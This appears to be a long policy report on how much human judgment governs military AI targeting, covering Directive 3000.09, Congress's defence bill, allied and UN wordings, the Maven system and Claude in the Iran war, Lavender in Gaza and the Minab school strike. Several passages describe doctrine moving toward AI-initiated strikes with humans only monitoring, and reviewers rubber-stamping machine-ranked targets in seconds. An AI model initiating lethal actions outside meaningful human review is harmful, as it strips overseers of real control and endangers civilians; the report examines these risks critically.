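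For the analyst who reviews 12 buildings out of 4,000, Directive 3000.09 does not require anyone to test the ranking against decoys, certify her training or show her what the program left out. The guided bomb has to meet the directive's standards, but it could meet all of them and still destroy a school if that was the building she chose.

Commanders must still obey the law of war, and the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI extend beyond weapons. A 2021 memo adds six tenets of "responsible AI", including real-time monitoring, but these have less force than a directive. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The auditors surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools for identifying targets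 and helping with tactical decisions. Four of the officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project once it was in use. The office that helps teach the tenets had filled only three of its 10 authorised posts by February 2026.

Ten projects are too few for a reliable estimate of the rate among 300, and some of the ten were at an early stage. Most of the teams had at least begun to follow the tenets. Still, the survey gives some reason to doubt that guidance alone will fill the gap the directive leaves around targeting software.

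### The unpublished targeting doctrine

Joint targeting doctrine is closer to the analyst's work. It sets out how American forces decide what to attack, including the steps long before anyone assigns a weapon. The Pentagon approved a new edition in April 2026 without announcing it. The new edition is unclassified but not public, and the latest public edition dates from 2018. Bloomberg News reviewed the new one, and NDTV carried its report.

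According to Bloomberg, a new chapter on the future of targeting describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning that a person initiates actions. The chapter predicts a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says that the speed of future war and adversaries' progress may require completely autonomous systems.

The same edition warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight and says that AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not provide them. Commanders remain responsible for obeying the law of war, whatever tools they use. Without the full text, it is hard to tell how important the new chapter is. The chapter is about the future and may influence what the services buy, but Bloomberg's account does not suggest that it authorises any particular system.

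When Bloomberg asked about the changes, a Pentagon official replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. These statements don't strictly contradict the doctrine, because they describe the present and the chapter concerns the future.

The statement fits less well with Directive 3000.09. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, an official cites the directive to support the claim that a human operator has always been in the loop. But the directive doesn't require this. It allows weapons that select and engage targets without further human intervention, and it exempts some of them from senior review. The officials may mean that a person always decides to switch the weapon on. But then "in the loop" would also describe the captain who sets her guns to fire by themselves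 for 30 minutes, and the phrase would no longer show whether anyone checks a particular target.

Operators could also shift from initiating actions to monitoring them largely outside the directive. Suppose a program first recommends which buildings to photograph, then sends drones to photograph them without asking, and finally adds the buildings to a strike list unless an officer objects. The officer has gone from approving each step to watching it happen, yet the program might never need a senior review as long as a person still assigns the weapon.

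### An update that is overdue

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required it to review the policy every year. President Trump signed the memorandum on 5 June, according to CFR, an American foreign policy think tank, so the deadline was 3 September. No news report of a reissued directive seems to have appeared by 4 December 2026. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished the update without publicity, as it did with the targeting doctrine. The January 2023 text appears to be the latest public version.

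The memorandum suggests what an update might contain. It calls for faster adoption of AI, fewer "unnecessary barriers" to deployment, and systems that are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It also keeps commanders accountable for how they use those systems. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and take corrective action as needed. An operator on the loop could meet that definition, and perhaps an engineer who fixes the software after a bad strike could too.

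The memorandum does not mention human judgment, so it does not require the Pentagon to keep or remove the directive's central clause. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official whom the Biden administration assigned to update the directive in 2022, told NOTUS that he was not especially worried about a revision because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, was more concerned and wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask what the department was considering. He had not received an answer when NOTUS spoke to him.

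### What Congress proposed

In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a version of the fiscal 2027 defence authorisation bill that would put some of these rules into law, including the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to the Arms Control Association, the bill would also require that people be able to supervise covered systems, intervene or stop them, and take manual control if a system fails. Systems would have to record the data and logic behind target selection, and the Pentagon would have to maintain a repository of failures and near misses.

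Those records could help expose nominal control, because an inquiry could see what the software showed an operator before she approved a strike, as well as the approval. The bill would also make the existing review process a legal requirement, so a future secretary could not drop it by rewriting a directive.

The bill may cover some of the software that Directive 3000.09 leaves out. NOTUS reports that the bill would bar the military from using AI to plan attacks without appropriate levels of human judgment. The headquarters program that ranks buildings could fall under that rule. However, the bill doesn't define appropriate human judgment, so an analyst with three seconds for each building might still satisfy the rule.

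The committee's text bans the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It does not ban AI in nuclear targeting, but a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would. The committee also largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to take full advantage of them, so its rules are meant to govern the expanded use of these weapons.

Small qualifications could weaken the new duties. S.4682, a bill with very similar provisions, requires human supervision only "when appropriate given system design" and only to the maximum extent practicable. If a contractor designs a munition without a data link, supervision may no longer be appropriate to its design, in which case the requirement would not apply to the weapons that are hardest to stop.

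The Pentagon would also need people to check the systems. The committee wants the department's operational testing office to ensure that they work against enemies who adapt, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

None of this is law yet. The House passed its version of the bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). An attempt to bring the Senate version to the floor failed on 14 July by 50 votes to 46, and the Senate had not taken up the bill by mid-November. Committee staff were negotiating a compromise. If Congress doesn't enact a final bill before 3 January 2027, both versions expire and the committees start again under Democratic leaders, since the Democrats won both chambers in November. Jack Reed, who co-wrote the bill on which the Senate provisions are largely based, is in line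 to chair the Senate committee.

### A command for autonomous warfare

The Pentagon is reorganising to field more autonomous systems. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced a plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters that would bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that Project Agincourt, the team preparing the command, aims to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January and reach an initial operating capability by 1 October 2027.

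It is unclear how much of this needs congressional approval. Vincent writes that a new combatant command must be authorised by law. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says that the president can create one under existing law if he notifies Congress, but that the special budget and buying powers Hegseth wants may need legislation. The Senate's defence bill would authorise a similar command, though in early December Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* suggested that the provision might not survive. Myers (2026) reports in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* that the start-up money depends on a separate budget bill whose passage is in doubt.

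MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports that the project's leaders want "competitions, exercises and combat performance" to decide which systems the Pentagon buys in quantity. This could give engineers better evidence than a controlled test range would. It could also favour what British researchers call effective control at the expense of meaningful control, because it is easier to count destroyed vehicles than to measure whether operators had time to notice civilians.

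The current directive still requires the senior reviews under the new buying process. A unit may try out a prototype in an exercise without approval for fielding. But the directive counts any operational use as fielding, even if the weapon is still formally a prototype. If the Army wanted to test its jam-proof munition in combat, the munition would need approval for fielding before its first combat flight, unless the Deputy Secretary waived the review. An updated directive could change these requirements.

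### Better definitions or firmer limits

Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the existing definitions and considers the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means a critical gap. Horowitz similarly says that he and his colleagues drafted the 2023 text to adapt to new technology. There is a good practical case for this approach because the services already know the categories and contractors design weapons around them. S.4656, a Senate bill, also uses the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon.

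A modest update could fix several of the problems above by making capability the test for both kinds of weapon, explaining when targeting software and the weapon it feeds count as one system, and specifying how much retraining amounts to a substantial change. Republican Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that a policy on AI can be outdated within six months. That is a reason to keep such details out of statute, because Congress may take longer than that to pass a correction.

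Better definitions would only determine which weapons go to review. Reviewers would still have to decide what "appropriate" means, and the Pentagon would be setting the standard for its own weapons. *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, from the Center for American Progress, calls for robust guardrails in the defence bill. Horowitz, though confident in the directive, also thinks Congress could usefully write the human's central role into law.

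A minimum time for human review would be a firmer limit than any the Senate committee is reported to have adopted. If the law required at least 60 seconds for each proposed target, the operator who clears 200 alerts an hour could clear no more than 60, and her unit would need four reviewers to keep the same pace. An inspector could check compliance from the log without interpreting the word "appropriate".

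Under the rule, an operator could wait out the minute while looking at something else, and a minute with one blurred image may tell her little. Operators defending a base under rocket fire can't wait 60 seconds. An autonomous weapon finds its target after the human decision, so the rule would either ban such weapons or have to apply to the commander's choice of search area.

To account for the rocket attack, a minimum review time could follow the directive's exemptions, which already separate the defence of people against sudden attacks from other uses of force. It would make most sense for planned strikes on buildings, where a few extra minutes usually make little difference to the attacker. Congress would still need a basis for choosing 60 seconds over 30 or 300. Simulator trials could show how often reviewers catch a wrongly listed school at each setting, provided their screens contain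 the information needed to recognise it.

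## How other states and the UN talks word the human role

The British, NATO and Australian wordings for the human role do not set a minimum number of seconds either. Like the American directive, they rely on adjectives such as "appropriate", which a force has to interpret for each weapon.

A hypothetical example makes the wordings easier to compare. An artillery unit wants to launch a loitering munition, a circling weapon like the imagined one that went through the Pentagon's review. The unit will send it into a four-by-five-kilometre area where enemy howitzers have been firing. For 40 minutes, the munition will look for anything that matches its stored profile of a howitzer and attack the first match. Nobody will be able to call it back, because the enemy jams every radio link in the area.

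### Britain

Britain's main policy paper on military AI is the Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022). It does not rule out AI in weapons but requires "context-appropriate human involvement in weapons which identify, select and attack targets", according to the Financial Times article *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*.

A British unit therefore has to involve a person, but how and when depends on the context. "Involvement" is a weaker word than "control". The officer who draws the box is involved in the attack, and so, arguably, is the technician who loads the howitzer profile. According to an article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, the wider policy partly makes up for this by treating context-appropriate involvement as the means to "meaningful human control". Joint Service Publication 936, the ministry's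 internal rules on AI, uses a third phrase, "appropriate human oversight". Nobody can oversee the munition once it flies into the jamming, so a strict reading would rule out launching it, while a looser one would count the checks before launch as oversight.

Britain told the UN in 2024 that it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any. The same submission defines such weapons as ones that operate without context-appropriate human involvement or outside human responsibility, so the promise is narrower than it sounds. If the ministry decides that setting the area where a munition may attack is enough human involvement, the munition is not "fully autonomous" and the promise doesn't cover it. The campaign group Article 36 made much the same criticism of the British position in 2013.

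In mid-2026 several outlets reported that Britain might loosen its policy. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report, says British defence officials were considering whether to lift requirements that humans always choose the targets. To Vima, a Greek newspaper, adds that the armed forces minister, Al Carns, left open the possibility of letting machines choose targets in exceptional cases. Because a named minister spoke on the record, it seems well established that Britain was discussing the change.

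It is less clear that the written policy would have to change. The sentence from the 2022 paper is already written on the assumption that some weapons select targets, and it doesn't require a person to choose each one. A minister could approve the loitering munition and argue that no restriction had been lifted. The change would be in practice. The British Army's Asgard network, for example, uses AI to find targets and suggest weapons for destroying them. It currently has a human in the loop, but *UK crossing the line as it implements use of AI*, by the British campaign group Drone Wars, cites a press report that it could technically run without human oversight. If so, the army could remove the person without building anything new.

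The government may since have gone further. *The UK's Drones Won't Always Ask Permission to Fire* (2026), a post on the aviation blog MiGFlug, reports that under the Defence Investment Plan of 30 June, some weapons would make targeting decisions without a human authorising each strike. A blog is weak evidence of government policy, but the claim is consistent with what Carns said a month earlier.

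### NATO and Australia

NATO adopted its Principles of Responsible Use for AI in 2021 and revised them in 2024. As quoted in The Cove, they call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and say that "clear human responsibility shall apply". The principles concern AI in defence generally, so they should also cover the headquarters program that ranks buildings, which the American directive does not cover.

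However, an officer can be clearly responsible for the loitering munition even though she can't affect it after launch. NATO's wording requires a force to make someone responsible for the attack and to take care over it, but it doesn't require that person to have had the time or information to decide well. The six dimensions from NATO's own researchers were meant to capture that.

Australia has not chosen a standard, according to the author on The Cove. Its Defence AI Policy of March 2026 requires lawfulness, adherence to values-based principles and proportionate controls, but the author argues that these requirements give a commander no guidance on what to do when an ally's software recommends a strike.

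The article illustrates the gap with a scenario in which a commander receives a strike recommendation from a partner's model, with a confidence of 0.94. He has 90 seconds to authorise the strike, and his legal officer has 30 seconds to advise him. He has never met the analysts who spent 16 hours studying the target. He asks the legal officer whether the partner's standard or their own applies. The strike goes well, but the commander has to improvise the procedure, and the article attributes the result to luck.

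The author says that, in practice, Australians deployed with allies follow whichever standard the ally built into its tool. This is one officer's reading of the public record, and classified orders may be more specific. If the claim is right, an Australian commander could work to the American wording on one deployment and the British wording on the next without anyone in Canberra having decided on this.

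The article proposes that Defence publish a matrix of five targeting phases, three tempos and three roles for AI, with a line of doctrine in each of the 45 cells, but the author leaves them all blank. The author also declines to recommend "meaningful human control" as a separate Australian standard, partly because Australia has to fight alongside the United States and Britain.

Australia's diplomats have taken a more definite position on the human role than the one in its doctrine. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, published by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the UN talks, lists Australia, Britain, Germany, Austria and Brazil among the supporters of "context-appropriate human judgement and control" in 2025. But Australia did not join the 42 states that called for "meaningful human control" that September.

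### China and Israel

China's position at the UN is more about which weapons to ban than what the operator should do. In December 2021, Human Rights Watch listed China among 40 countries that wanted new law on autonomous weapons, but with the note "on use only". A ban on use alone would still let a state develop, build and stockpile loitering munitions. In September 2026, a Chinese delegate supported the "continuous development of rules" under the weapons convention and asked for a next step acceptable to everyone, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Neither position gives operators a test to apply before launch.

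Israel's military has described the human role most directly when defending its targeting software. In its 2024 response to press reports about Lavender, quoted on The Cove, it called the system a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that such systems are "designed to aid human analysis, not to replace it". This statement of purpose does not require an analyst to check a second source or spend a set amount of time on a target, so it isn't enough to judge whether the analysis in a given case was adequate.

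### One munition under each wording

The UN's group of governmental experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) has gone into more detail than any of these governments. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December, calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists measures states should take to ensure it. A human has to assess the legal obligations, and the people responsible have to limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. The weapon must not significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, and states should make sure that someone can deactivate it in time or that it can destroy or disable itself.

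The loitering munition largely satisfies this list. It is limited to one type of target, an area of 20 square kilometres, 40 minutes and a single warhead. Nobody can switch it off by radio, but the draft joins deactivation and self-destruction with "and/or", so a timer that destroys the munition after 40 minutes would be enough. The munition would fail if its software could expand the area whenever it found no target there.

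| Wording | Is the munition allowed? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| United States: "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Yes, after senior review | Whether the officials accept the design, tests and training |
| Britain: "context-appropriate human involvement" | Probably | Whether planning alone is enough involvement for this area |
| NATO: "appropriate levels of judgment and care" | Probably | Whether a person is clearly responsible |
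| Australia: no published standard for the human role | Unclear | The legal review, and perhaps an ally's rules |
| UN draft of December 2025 | Yes, with a self-destruct timer | Whether a human has assessed the legal effects and the limits hold |
| "Meaningful human control over individual attacks", as Article 36 proposed it | Only if the box is small enough | Whether the commander knows what else is in it |
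| Additions proposed by the ICRC | Yes, against howitzers | Whether the target is military by nature and the profile excludes people |

None of these wordings clearly forbids the munition just because it has no radio link. They differ more when the mission changes. If the unit enlarged the box to 400 square kilometres and extended the flight to six hours, a commander could no longer know much about what the munition might meet. Article 36's wording would then rule out its use. The British and American wordings might too, but only if someone in the ministry or the Pentagon decided the human role was no longer appropriate.

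The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asks states to restrict autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. It gives the example of a civilian bus that soldiers borrow for a day. The bus is a lawful target while it carries them but is protected again once it returns to its route, and a munition launched before then cannot detect the change. A howitzer does not change status in this way. The ICRC would include its ban on weapons that target people in the same text, because it can hardly imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not risk hitting civilians, the wounded or surrendering soldiers.

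The unit could also try to avoid the UN rules by choosing its target more precisely. When the experts finished their text in September 2026, their chair said for the record that a "specific group of targets" means one that the people planning the attack have determined themselves, according to the United Nations transcript. The Pentagon distinguishes groups from classes in almost the same way, so the munition would probably fall outside the UN definition if the unit sent it to attack one battery that a scout had found.

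### The argument over "judgment" and "control"

The United States accepts that people must exercise judgment, but at the March 2026 session its delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to the Lieber Institute. American negotiators argue that existing law does not require terms like "meaningful human control" and that these could restrict the use of lawful weapons against enemies who accept no such restriction. They also worry that focusing on technical control over the machine can distract from the commander's responsibility for the attack.

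The loitering munition shows why the objection has some merit. Suppose the box is open desert and the unit's only other way to stop the howitzers is to shell all 20 square kilometres. A treaty that required a working radio link would rule out the munition, so the unit would shell the box instead. If a family of herders were camped there, the rule would put them in more danger. A commander with good information about the area could have judged the risk correctly without any control over the munition after launch.

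Russia's delegate called human control an important element in complying with the law, but wanted states to choose its forms and methods themselves and saw no convincing case for new restrictions. A government can therefore accept the term "control" while rejecting any outside check on what it means.

Supporters of a treaty answer that the American wording requires too little. An operator who sincerely trusts a misleading screen would still meet its good-faith standard. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, told the March session that people can be meaningfully responsible only if they have meaningful control. Under the American position, if the munition dives on a tractor, the commander remains accountable because she sent it. The campaigners would ask whether she could have known about the tractor, because if she couldn't, the inquiry would be blaming someone who wasn't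 meaningfully responsible.

Austria adds that without shared rules, many national interpretations could undermine the law. Under the present wordings, two allies could launch identical munitions into the same valley, one with a 20-minute limit and one with none, and both could call the human role appropriate.

"Control" is not much more precise than "judgment", and "context-appropriate" is as open to interpretation as "appropriate". Human Rights Watch partly concedes this in its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026). It considers the substance more important than the term, and asks for an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack such control. The December draft directed states to ensure control but did not clearly prohibit weapons that made control impossible.

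The treaty side has the better reply on this point. The American objection applies to a fixed threshold, such as a compulsory data link or 60 seconds for every target, and the draft's list contains none. States would have to limit area, duration and the number of attacks, but they would choose the figures, so a warship and a munition over a city could have very different limits. The United States could still object that courts and rivals would use the list to second-guess its figures. That would be an objection to outside scrutiny, and it wouldn't show that the list imposes the same limits on every system.

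The best-known evidence for a treaty supports the case for one less well. The Lieber Institute's essay cites accounts from Gaza, where operators reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each target, to show how a flexible standard for human judgment can be met in name only. But those operators formally approved the strikes, and the UN draft covers only autonomous weapons, so a treaty based on it would probably not have applied to Lavender, the targeting software. The essay suggests minimum review procedures and stricter control for high-risk functions, which a government could adopt for targeting software without a treaty.

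### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to the chair, the report requires control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the international law that applies in armed conflict, and specifies how people exercise both.

He and the Turkish delegate both used the phrase "control and human judgment", whereas the December draft had "human judgement and control". In the new order, "human" describes only the judgment. This may have made the phrase easier for the United States to accept, since it had refused "human control" six months earlier.

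Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others also insisted on changes that removed references to ethical considerations and to design and development from the text. Leaving out design and development matters for the human role because designers decide what an operator can later see and stop. However, the chair said the text still has measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life.

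The talks also dropped a requirement that weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. States had deleted it from an earlier draft, and in January Human Rights Watch called for its return. It was back by July, and in August the ICRC urged states to keep it, arguing that it put the ban on indiscriminate weapons into practice. It was removed again in September. Existing law would still require a state buying the loitering munition to be able to anticipate and limit its effects. But the agreed text would not require the state to show how reliably the munition distinguishes a howitzer from a tractor, or to be able to reconstruct afterwards why it dived.

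States adopted the text by consensus but disagreed about what it meant. Before the adoption, Turkey recorded its understanding that "control and human judgment" creates no standard beyond existing law and does not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. In Turkey's view, a weapon may act autonomously within mission parameters that a human authorised earlier. Turkey also said that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument. Austria saw the same text as the foundation for such an instrument, but complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

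### The Review Conference of November 2026

The convention's members met in Geneva on 16 November to decide what to do with the experts' text. Human Rights Watch (2026), in a joint appeal with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, called on them to open negotiations on a new protocol and finish within a year. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

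Support had grown quickly. In early September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, 70 of them among the convention's 128 members. Halfway through the conference, the Stop Killer Robots campaign counted 98 (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Khaama Press, citing Reuters, puts the number at around 100. In October, 163 states voted in a UN General Assembly committee for a resolution calling for states to negotiate an instrument. Voting for a resolution in New York is easier for a government than committing to treaty talks in Geneva, so 98 is probably the better guide to how many would take part willingly.

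The plan could not pass by majority vote, because the convention works by consensus and any member can block a proposal. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed it. According to Yeni Şafak, the conference's president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, told reporters that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate" in the mandate, and the members settled on "develop". "Negotiate" suggests that states are already bargaining over commitments they expect to accept, whereas a government can help develop an instrument and decide later whether to be bound by it.

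The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November with a two-year mandate for a group of governmental experts to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026.

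The new mandate goes further than earlier ones. In 2021 the members agreed only to consider proposals and elaborate possible measures, over ten days of meetings the following year. In 2023 they asked for elements of an instrument, and now they have asked for the instrument itself. But the governments that removed predictability and explainability in September can also block the next text.

The experts must still decide whether the rules will be legally binding and whether they will include the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Thöni expects the talks to clarify which weapons states can prohibit and which they can only regulate. For the unit with the loitering munition, the outcome will depend largely on whether "control" requires operators to know what is in the area where the munition may strike, or only to set that area's boundaries.

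If the talks fail, supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as other states did for anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions. They would not need American or Russian consent, but the treaty would not bind either country unless it joined. In the meantime, existing law and their own policies still bind armed forces. None of the texts under discussion in Geneva would govern an analyst who approves targets from a list.

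## What people do when AI helps choose targets

An analyst who approves targets from a list works near the end of what armed forces call the kill chain, the steps from finding a target to hitting it and checking the result. Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and weapons crews traditionally shared this work, but software now does some of it at almost every step. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* reports that American officials told Bloomberg the software had cut hours of work to minutes.

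### The Maven Smart System

The officials were talking about the Maven Smart System, which grew out of a Pentagon project that began in 2017. Its main software contractor is Palantir Technologies, an American data company. ExecutiveGov's article *Cameron Stanley* describes a single interface that combines sensor and intelligence feeds and lets users identify targets, compare possible responses and track the results. Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, says Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems.

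Maven had a large role in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Stanley said Maven also identified which friendly unit was best placed to strike a target and generated courses of action, including the munitions and direction of attack. US Central Command, which ran the American strikes, also used Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Claude helped with intelligence assessments, target identification and battle simulations. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude worked inside Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

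These accounts describe the software's capabilities much better than they describe how any operator used it. For example, they don't show how many suggestions staff rejected. Anthropic's chief executive said he did not know whether or how the military had used the company's software to select targets, according to Amnesty International USA.

### From raw data to a ranked list

The invented case of the warehouse, a suspected ammunition store with eleven neighbours, helps show where people using a system like Maven can still change the outcome.

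The first step is data fusion, in which software merges satellite images, drone video, phone signals and old database entries into one symbol on a map. An analyst sees the symbol and, if the interface allows it, can open the sources behind it. She can also separate reports that the software wrongly merged, or correct an entry. But last week's photograph and a five-year-old database entry may look equally current on the map. Two reports from the same informant may look like independent confirmation, and a report in an unconnected database won't appear.

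In detection, software searches the images for objects, draws a box around each lorry it finds outside the warehouse and attaches a confidence score. The analyst can change a label or ask for another picture. Omissions are harder for her to correct, because nothing on the screen draws her eye to a lorry the software missed. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, that put Maven's accuracy at identifying objects at about 60 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. The current version may be much better.

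The software then nominates the warehouse as a target and assembles a folder of evidence. The analyst can reject the nomination, request more intelligence or add her own report. The software may have chosen the evidence because it fits a military pattern, so the folder may not show that an aid agency rents the building. "No civilians reported" might also mean only that nobody looked for them.

People read the highest-ranked folders first. Suppose the software ranks targets by multiplying each one's military value by the probability that the identification is correct. The warehouse, with a value of 90 and a probability of 0.6, scores 54. A radar with a value of 50 and a probability of 0.95 scores 47.5. The warehouse goes to the top of the list despite a 40 per cent chance that it isn't an ammunition store. An officer who sees both the value and the probability can move it down or send a drone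 for another look. If she sees only the ranking, she may take first place as a sign that the evidence is strong.

### From the list to the strike

Weapon matching pairs a target, such as a warehouse, with an aircraft and a bomb. A planner sees a few options and can choose among them or wait. If the software searches only for weapons that can arrive within 30 minutes, it will leave out a smaller bomb that could arrive in two hours, and the planner may not realise that option exists.

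For the legal and collateral checks, software draws the expected blast area and estimates how many civilians are inside it. A lawyer and a targeting officer can ask for a smaller weapon or a different time, or advise against the strike. The civilian estimate relies on the label from the earlier steps. If displaced families have moved into the warehouse, the software might count the eleven neighbours and miss forty people inside the building.

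The commander then receives a summary and can approve, refuse or postpone the strike, or ask questions. Small Wars Journal's *Human-in-the-Loop or Loophole* (2026) proposes three tests of whether this is a real decision. The tests largely match the NATO team's dimensions of understanding the system, time and freedom of choice. To pass the first, she must know what the system can't tell apart, such as a fighter with a weapon and a civilian with a shovel. But she could pass all three and still bomb the families, because her folder doesn't mention them.

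During the strike, software guides the weapon and updates the map. Depending on the weapon, the crew may be able to divert or abort it, but they need to know of a reason to do so. If a missile flies for an hour toward a warehouse that nobody is watching, the crew won't learn that a bus has parked outside.

Software then compares images from before and after the strike and marks the warehouse as destroyed. An analyst can check for civilian deaths and order an inquiry. If she doesn't, the system may record a successful strike on an ammunition store, and engineers may later use that record to train it. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that the biggest risk is "about whether anyone checks the answer afterwards".

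### How long each review can take

Faster software usually means more target nominations, and reviewers have to keep up. In a hypothetical headquarters, four reviewers working ten hours each have a total of 2,400 minutes a day. If one person reviews each nomination, they can spend an average of 12 minutes on each when there are 200 a day, but only 72 seconds when there are 2,000.

A reviewer with 12 minutes could open the newest satellite image, search a second database and call the analyst who wrote the report. With 72 seconds, she could do perhaps one of these. The headquarters would need 40 reviewers to keep the original 12 minutes.

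It could also divide the time unevenly. If reviewers spent 30 seconds on each of 1,800 apparently simple cases, they would have 7.5 minutes for each of the other 200. This is probably the best use of four people, but someone has to decide which cases are simple. If software decides, a school that the database lists with high confidence as a barracks will get 30 seconds of review.

### Lavender in Gaza

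The best-known figures on review times come from Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. They described Lavender, a system that scored people on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. The officers said it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Another system, the Gospel, recommended buildings as targets, and a third, Where's Daddy?, alerted the army when a marked man entered his family home.

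The figure of about 20 seconds per target comes from one of these officers, who said he mainly checked that the target was a man. According to the officers, the army approved Lavender for this use after checking a sample of several hundred people and finding it right about 90 per cent of the time. The people it wrongly identified included some who had the same name as a militant or had been given a militant's old phone. The 20-second check would miss most of these errors because it mainly confirmed the target's sex.

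If the 10 per cent error rate held for all 37,000 people, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700. This figure does not estimate wrongful deaths, because the army did not attack everyone on the list. Four reviewers working ten hours a day could review the list in just over five days if they spent 20 seconds on each person, but would need 185 days if they spent 12 minutes.

The army disputed this account, describing Lavender as just a database and denying that it used AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It said analysts had to examine each target independently to confirm that an attack would comply with international law and the army's own rules. The officers were anonymous and described only part of a large organisation, so their figures may not represent every unit. But they had worked with the system, and a rule requiring independent checks doesn't show that analysts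 carried them out. The army could settle much of the dispute by publishing how long reviews took and how many targets analysts rejected.

### The war with Iran and the school in Minab

American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, and the number reached 13,000 after a month, according to O'Connor. The first day averaged one target every 86 seconds, but planners had chosen targets before the war began, so this rate doesn't measure review time. Steven Feldstein, a former US official at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that operators had very little time to review intelligence, but he gave no figure.

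On that first day, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Drop Site News reporters counted at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). Bloomberg reports that at least 123 children died. President Trump at one point blamed Iran. In March, a preliminary military inquiry found that the United States was responsible and had used outdated targeting data, according to reports cited in Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026).

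The school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. The IRGC still used buildings on the same block, Just Security notes, and those were lawful targets. By 2017, walls separated the school from the base, and a commercial satellite image from 2018 showed a football pitch and playground markings. In 2019, American analysts noticed the changes and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The main database still listed the site as an IRGC facility, NDTV reports. The New York Times reported that targeting staff had used seven-year-old imagery that did not show the school, which is hard to reconcile with the 2018 image.

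Staff entered the site into Maven along with other potential targets, and it emerged as a recommended target for the first day. Officials involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that some Central Command personnel had relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag outdated information. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding problems in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

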